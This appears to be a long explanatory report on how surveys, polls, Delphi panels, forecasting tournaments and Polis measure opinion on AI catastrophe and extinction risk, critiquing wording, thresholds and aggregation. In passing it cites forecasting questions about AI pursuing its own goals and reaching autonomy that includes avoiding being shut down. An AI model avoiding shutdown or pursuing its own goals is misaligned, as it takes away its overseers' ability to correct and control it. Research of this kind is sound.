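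All of these dates are from autumn 2023. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still cites 2047 but warns that other framings produce substantially different results. AI Impacts describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" in the title of its 2024 results. Anyone who quotes 2047 should therefore present it as what researchers expected in 2023 when asked one particular question.

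### What researchers mention unprompted

The AI Impacts questions mentioned extinction explicitly. The UCL team instead asked researchers an open question about their biggest worry, and 3% named existential risk. Critics of the AI Impacts survey might consider this figure more trustworthy because the question did not suggest the answer.

But when a question allows only one answer, a concern that everyone ranks second scores zero. If 100 researchers all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and 97 of them worried most about misinformation while the other three worried most about catastrophe, their answers would produce both the median of 5% and the 3% who chose catastrophe.

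AI Impacts used a closed list to ask about concern and got very different results. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. For every scenario, more than 30% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The spread of false information ranked highest at 86%, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Disinformation was also among the top worries in the UCL survey, so the results are similar for the most pressing worries but differ in whether the less pressing ones appear at all.

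Closed lists also have weaknesses. Respondents don't have to choose between scenarios, because they can rate all eleven as serious concerns. They also tend to accept the list they are given. Only 115 respondents used the "other" option to add a scenario, and 75% of those said their addition deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues also point out that a high rating could mean that a scenario is especially likely, especially disastrous, or both.

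Questions about general optimism can also miss beliefs about catastrophe, because people who expect AI to turn out well may still think a disaster is possible. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors that Grace and colleagues describe, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17% were pessimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

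Answers to agree-or-disagree questions also depend partly on how people interpret the wording. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Two people who both put the chance at 3% could answer differently, because one might call that plausible and the other might not.

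### Dietterich's objection

Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He said asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Some questions also require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

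The complaint about the assumption is correct for the question in which respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. The chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines is then 0.5 × 10%, or 5%. Reporting the 10% without the condition doubles the researcher's estimate. But the three questions about extinction don't contain this assumption, and two of them have the same median of 5%, so removing the assumption would not have changed the headline.

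It is harder to judge whether the questions plant the idea of a threat. The AI Impacts FAQ points out that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Respondents could also type 0%, and 42% of them gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. Still, asking for the probability of extinction suggests that it is worth estimating.

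Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven complained mainly that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's abilities or when it would have them. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret, but it might not lower them. Of the three questions, the one about loss of control came closest to describing a mechanism, and it drew the highest answers.

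Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The FAQ adds that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried, which, if true, would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The survey showed that this assumption was false, and that finding does not depend on the respondents being good forecasters.

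Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their numbers. He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail. Grace largely agrees about the numbers, which the FAQ describes as rough estimates that need more dedicated analysis. The two disagree mostly about whether publishing rough estimates in the meantime informs or misleads people.

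Some critics also suspect that the survey's funders influenced its framing, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents. The team has put all the questions and the anonymised answers online, so readers can judge the framing for themselves.

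### Does 5% mean 5%?

Few people have practice telling a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-million chance. When a survey asks for a percentage, respondents may think only of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and write 5% to mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

One experiment suggests that wording could have an enormous effect. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A drop of that size would turn an answer of 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

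The experiment doesn't show which answers are closer to what people believe. It changed both the examples and the format, and either could have caused the drop. Percentages may raise estimates because they make tiny numbers awkward to write. But an example like lightning could equally lower estimates, by suggesting that 1 in 300,000 is about the right size for an answer. A survey could separate the two effects by giving some people the examples with a percentage box, and others the "1 in X" format without examples.

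In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that the researchers' 5% is roughly what it appears to be. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also gave much higher answers, and if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean. Grace does suspect that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but this hardly affects the results. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, changing the 1% to 0.0001% leaves the median at 5% and lowers the mean only from 15.6% to 15.4%.

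The argument about whole numbers works well against the idea that people are rounding. It is less convincing against the possibility that many people write 5% without calculating anything, as a conventional way to say "small but worth mentioning". The 2025 paper is more cautious than the FAQ and says that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, although their quantitative training may protect them.

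Grace also argues that if examples of rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give lower numbers, since they have probably come across such examples. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines instead gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. This is weak evidence that reflection raises the estimate, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

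Offering ready-made ranges creates other problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave its Harvard audience a set of ranges instead of an empty box. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, which the paper counted as 50%. The paper also added "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to imagine AI development that nobody tries to slow down. Because the people were different too, there is no way to tell how much these changes contributed to the audience's high estimates.

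### Belief and priority among voters

Polls of the public rarely ask for a percentage and usually offer phrases such as "somewhat likely", with a different threshold in each poll. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 US adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. When Politico's pollsters asked in September how big the risk was, 63% chose "moderate" or higher.

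These figures probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions. On one chart, they would appear to show belief in extinction halving within eight months and then more than doubling. "Destroy humanity" could mean ruining civilisation, while going extinct means that everyone dies. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy option for people who are unsure, and someone can consider a risk moderate without thinking it likely.

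The Argument's poll also measured salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so and left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. The other 4% who ranked AI that high did not think extinction likely, so most voters who prioritize AI seem to have a different concern, perhaps jobs.

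The headline's claim that the 25% "don't care" goes too far. The voters had only two choices, and someone may care a lot about AI but rank the cost of living and health care higher, or doubt that politicians can do anything about it. But the result shows that a belief in likely extinction, as people express it to pollsters, has little influence on what they want politicians to deal with first. The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, expects this to change quickly if the danger becomes real to people, as opinion did after the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

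### How the alternative changes support for a policy

Answers to policy questions depend heavily on which alternatives are offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 10 and 11 survey of 1,007 likely US voters, in which the institute tested several ways of asking about regulation. Many questions made voters choose between two policies.

| Policy | Alternative | Chose the policy | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
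|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the data-centre ban differed by 19 points between the two pairings, even though the institute worded the ban identically in both. The alternative ought to matter, so this is not a framing effect in the strict sense. A voter can consistently prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no rules. But reporting that 57% of voters want to ban local data centres is misleading if the report leaves out the other choice.

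Removing the alternative altogether can raise support much further. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The ban on more powerful AI is a similar proposal, which the institute described to voters in one pairing as lasting until research proves such systems safe. Only 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. The two proposals set different thresholds, since AI could become more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But the 61-point gap probably also reflects how easy it is to agree with a sensible-sounding statement that mentions no drawbacks.

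Another of these statements said both that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Because respondents gave one answer to both parts, their belief about the risk can't be separated from their policy preference. The 84% who agreed may have held both views, or they may have felt strongly about one and simply not objected to the other.

The institute also compared eight questions about federal oversight. Support ranged from 59% for federal testing of top models for national-security risks to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Support averaged about 68% across the five forced-choice questions and 65% across the three that asked voters to support or oppose a single proposal, so the format made little difference. The eight questions describe different policies, so the 19-point range does not measure the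 effect of wording alone. But all eight proposals had majority support, so that support is unlikely to depend on one particular wording, at least among questions written by the same organisation.

### From a poll result to a slogan

A sponsor can misrepresent the answers to even a well-worded question when it announces the result. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, ran a poll in which 5% of Americans backed the status quo. The institute announced this as "95% of Americans don't want a race", which counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of racing. But people may dislike the status quo for many reasons, and someone who wants more regulation might still want the United States to beat China.

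In the AI Policy Institute's figures, 78% of voters chose mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, 8% chose no regulation, and 14% were unsure. A campaigner could announce that 92% reject an unregulated industry, but that figure would include the voters who were unsure.

The AI Policy Institute overstates one of its own results in a similar way. In a chart heading, it claims that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. The eight measures in that chart do, with support between 66% and 77%, but elsewhere in the same report Republican support is 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allies.

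## Delphi studies and forecasting panels

Delphi studies and some forecasting panels show participants what others answered and why, then let them change their own answers. Participants can discover that they misread a question, or come across a strong argument for or against the risk that they hadn't seen before. Ordinary surveys don't give respondents this chance. If some people took the AI Impacts question about losing control of AI to mean "how likely is extinction once control has gone?", they had no way of finding out that they had misread it.

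Written reasons also help readers interpret the results, since a median of 5% looks the same whether respondents doubt that advanced AI will arrive or expect it to arrive and stay under control. However, panellists may move towards the majority simply because it is the majority. Delphi organisers try to limit this by keeping panellists anonymous, so that a famous professor's comment carries no more authority than a junior analyst's.

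### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and appealed through professional networks. Panelists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team could track responses only for the first two methods, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey.

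The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members were in North America or Europe, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. The entry requirements favoured people who work on AI risk, and the team acknowledges that volunteers for such a study may be more worried than other experts. Panellists rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, and specialists in a risk may take it more seriously than their colleagues do. This rule left 163 people eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 eligible to rate environmental harm.

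In the first round, in September 2025, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to the risk, and how much responsibility each kind of actor had for dealing with it. They could give reasons for their answers.

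In October, panellists received histograms of the group's ratings along with anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. The team repeated the process in November with the October results. Of the original 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The comments show panellists responding to one another. In a discussion of AI systems that work less well for some groups, one expert responded to two others by asking whether "harm" meant all the damage done or only the damage beyond what would happen without AI. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Another panellist complained that colleagues were treating users as innocent victims of toxic content, when most of it comes from users who provoke the AI. A one-off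 survey would probably have missed both the ambiguity in the question and the disagreement about causes.

Panellists saw an AI-generated summary above the comments. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, it condensed twelve comments into one paragraph that began with the views of the most concerned experts. Panellists short of time could have read only the summary, so the language model's emphasis may have affected some revisions. Saeri and colleagues say they checked all the AI-assisted content.

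### When agreement counts as consensus

For vulnerability and responsibility, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% matching it exactly. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) Consensus was much more common at the top of the scale. Panellists reached it on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

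The rule itself may explain some of this difference. If the median is 5, the top rating, at least half of the panel must have chosen 5, which nearly meets the second condition. A median of 3 is possible even if ratings are spread evenly across the scale. But the first condition is stricter at the top, where only ratings of 4 and 5 are within one point of the median.

The team set no consensus threshold for severity, because panellists gave probability distributions instead of single ratings. The panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, but agreed much more about who is exposed to AI risks. They also had no shared top priority. When each picked three main concerns from the 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists.

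A panel's answers could converge because its members learned something or because they conformed. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. After seeing that the median is 5%, each moves halfway towards it without having learned anything about AI. Their new answers are 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 32.5%. The median is still 5%, but the mean has fallen from 15.6% to 10.3%. Saeri and colleagues report means, so conformity alone could have changed their headline figures.

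Their main text gives the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from it how much panellists influenced one another. Any movement is also harder to interpret because the later questionnaires already contained each person's earlier answers, which made it easiest to change nothing, and because 58 people dropped out. If those people held unusual views, agreement could have risen without anyone changing their mind. A future study could separate learning from conformity by randomly assigning panellists to see either only the reasons or only the numbers.

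### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity across all levels of harm.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
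| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether because of misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the panel's answers and recomputing the mean. The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the mean might have differed with other experts of the same kind. It is not the range of the panel's opinions, and it does not have a 95% chance of containing the true risk.

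The rubric describes "catastrophic" outcomes for ten areas of harm. Examples include more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion, a worldwide collapse of democracy, a total surveillance state and, for infrastructure, several countries without power. The team admits that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

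The financial threshold is especially hard to interpret. The rubric describes it as "economic collapse" but starts at $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. An expert who relied on the words would probably give a much lower probability than one who relied on the number. The team raised the threshold from $10 billion after six people tested the survey, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

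The 21.5% therefore isn't comparable to an estimate of extinction, since humanity could recover from many such catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues note that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

Readers also can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they only ever happened together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

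They also warn that their 10% mark is only a reference point for comparing the risks, and that small changes to the rubric could push some risks across it. Yet they argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing US dam safety guidelines. This argument relies heavily on a figure that is very sensitive to the rubric. In a heading on its summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team goes further and states that the 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, although it attributes the figure to experts in the text below.

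### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change one another's forecasts, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons and other sources. Participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and reasons, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Each team summarized the main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

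Organisers can pay forecasters for accuracy when the outcome will soon be known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that feedback on existential risk is very slow. Organisers also could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions were closest got the highest scores. Suppose the experts' median forecast is 3% and the superforecasters' is 0.4%. Someone who predicted 4% and 0.5% would score higher than someone who predicted 20% and 10%, whatever either of them believed about AI.

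Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who judge evidence well can also predict what other careful people will conclude from it. Hadshar reports some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts to 2100. In the tournament, people with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's views.

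The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and about extinction, which it defined as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
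| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Reporting a single figure for the tournament hides the gap between experts and superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write in their introduction that its forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of it.

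The groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

A survey after the tournament tested whether the gap came from different expectations about when AGI would arrive. Among those who answered, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When both groups assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the medians were 6% and 1%, a sixfold difference. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 7% and 3%, little more than a twofold difference. In percentage points, however, assuming AGI by 2070 widened the gap for 2100 from about 2 to 5. Timing seems to matter, but the groups also disagree about how dangerous AGI would be once it exists.

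Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the incentives to share good arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially on questions about the distant future, where they faced little danger of being proved wrong. In support, they report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

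The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes the danger will come from far more capable AI would also give ordinary forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later. The second is stronger evidence, because a person can hold an unusual view and still know that it is unusual. It suggests that some participants spent much of their time among people who agreed with them. The tournament's near-term results don't settle who was right, since the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covered.

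### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method, called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 "skeptics", made up of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. The institute deliberately made the groups the same size, so their sizes don't show how common each view is.

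Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition excludes a future in which a large and prosperous population has permanently lost control to AI, so both groups' estimates could be lower than their estimates of existential risk in the broader sense would have been.

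The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small change was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The institute could largely rule out laziness and misunderstanding as the main causes of the remaining gap, because participants had put in a lot of time and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

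Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates, usually ones that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether an organisation then called ARC Evals would find that AI systems had reached a certain level of autonomy, including the ability to avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

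An invented example shows why good cruxes are so hard to find. Suppose a concerned participant thinks that a warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 35% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The participant's overall estimate is

0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 25%

A skeptic's estimate stays close to zero whether or not the sign appears. The gap between the two sides widens to about 35 points if it appears and narrows to about 10 if it doesn't. If both sides give the sign a 60% chance, the expected gap is still 25 points, so neither expects the answer to bring them closer. The expected gap shrinks only if they disagree about how likely the sign is. If the skeptic instead gives it a 20% chance, and a referee takes the midpoint of 40%, the expected gap falls to about 20 points. People who expect similar events before 2030 but very different ones afterwards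 will therefore find few useful cruxes.

The most important disagreements were about the longer term. The groups differed on how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the two groups were much closer. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But this question covered more outcomes: AI causing extinction, halving the human population, or reducing average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The narrower gap could come from the longer period, the milder outcomes or both. Still, a median of 30% shows that the skeptics were far from confident that AI would turn out well. Some of them thought even a 1% risk of extinction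 was high, and one argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of disaster should lead to the same policies.

### Stubbornness or different starting points?

The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that a sudden end to humanity is therefore unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived, and feared that humans would fare no better against something more intelligent. This group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

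People with such different starting points can respond reasonably to the same evidence and still end up further apart. Suppose both sides see evidence that is twice as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe than if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, each person should double the odds they give to catastrophe. Someone who began at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, moves to odds of 2 to 3, or 40%. Someone who began at 0.1% moves to about 0.2%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

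Different starting points don't completely excuse how little participants changed their views, though. The fact that a thoughtful person studied the subject for weeks and reached a very different conclusion is also evidence. Participants who barely changed their views must have thought that their opponents' judgment carried little information, or that they had already taken it into account.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is more likely because participants saw a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new information than because they wanted to fit in. If so, people may be learning from those they trust and discounting everyone else, which looks much like stubbornness to an outsider.

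### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project follows the same people over time instead of bringing opponents together. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding report, describes monthly surveys of a panel known as LEAP, which includes computer scientists, economists, other specialists, about 60 superforecasters and roughly 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public participants took an active part in earlier studies, and the institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

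Panellists help to write some of the questions. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute explained that it had, for example, asked them to list the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey. The early surveys contained little about catastrophe, because the institute usually studies risk in separate projects with specialists.

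That changed with the ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Panellists made separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

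| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each figure applies only if its scenario comes true. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and treats every other case as slow, would put the overall risk by 2100 at 3.6%, not 10%. Faster progress may not explain the whole fivefold difference between the scenarios, because respondents may also imagine other changes in a world with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation.

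*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario assumes advances that experts dispute, such as robots that can do household chores. Panellists who expect less progress must either make a forecast for a world they consider unlikely or ignore part of the description. The 2% is therefore not a clear estimate of the risk if AI stops improving.

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. In Pew's survey, by contrast, the public was more likely than experts to expect "major harm" from AI. This suggests that people without technical knowledge don't expect more of every kind of harm than experts do, and that how the two groups compare depends heavily on the size of the event.

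This question is also a rough check on the Delphi study, because both use a $100 billion threshold. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event would happen by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by then. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Its rubric also included harms to rights and democracy, which could explain some of the difference, but its members were probably also more worried.

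In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

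These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, or about 60% overall, so their overall chance passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

Superforecasters and experts now seem closer on timing than they were in 2022. Hadshar reports that in the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, 14 years later than the experts' median of 2046. The superforecasters' median is now three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions differ, so the newer dates aren't comparable with those from the tournament, only the gaps between the groups.

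LEAP can measure changes of mind more directly by repeating a question. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters' mean rose more.

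Nine months of visible AI progress is a more likely explanation than debate, because the institute had not paired the groups to persuade each other. Panellists may also have read the published results of earlier surveys and conformed to them somewhat. Most people (74%) stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. The scale measures how important AI will be, not whether its effects will be good or bad, so a superforecaster could raise AI from the level of credit cards to that of electricity without changing their p(doom).

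## Agree-or-disagree maps: Polis and its relatives

In most surveys and panels, the organisers decide what to ask, but in Polis, an open-source program begun in 2012, participants write many of the statements that others vote on. Governments, campaigners and AI companies have used it. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, an analysis of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff (2026) notes that reports on Polis results usually lead with the number of opinion groups.

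### From statements to a table of votes

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how the Polis software turns votes into a map. The organiser writes a prompt and usually some "seed" statements, so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's.

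According to Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, Polis co-founder Colin Megill has defended the lack of replies by arguing that most people on social media never write anything, so a tool that relies on clicking can involve more of them. He has also argued that votes without replies fit into a table, which a computer can easily analyse.

The table has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Polis enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on every statement, so many cells are empty at first. Polis fills each one with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 pass, the average is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4, so everyone who hasn't voted on the statement gets 0.4. Polis leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, unless they have voted on every statement available to them.

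Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. The effect is milder than this suggests, because Polis subtracts each statement's average from its whole column before drawing the map. The filled-in votes become zeros, so a statement that someone hasn't voted on doesn't move that person on the map in any direction.

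However, the zeros pull people who have cast few votes towards the centre, which makes them look like moderates. Polis compensates by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person has voted on. The distance doubles for someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements. This assumes that the person's remaining votes would be about as distinctive as the first 25. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails, because Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first. They also found a bug that counted rejected statements as voted on, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

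### Flattening the table

If a conversation has 100 statements, each participant's votes form a point in a space with 100 dimensions. Polis reduces these to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which first finds the direction in which participants differ most. It gives each statement a weight, multiplies each person's adjusted votes by the weights, and adds up the results to get that person's position on the first axis. If people who expect advanced AI soon also tend to fear it, statements about both subjects get large weights, and a single axis captures both opinions. The second axis, at right angles to the first, captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Together, the axes define the plane that minimises the sum of squared distances between people's positions in the full space and their positions on the map.

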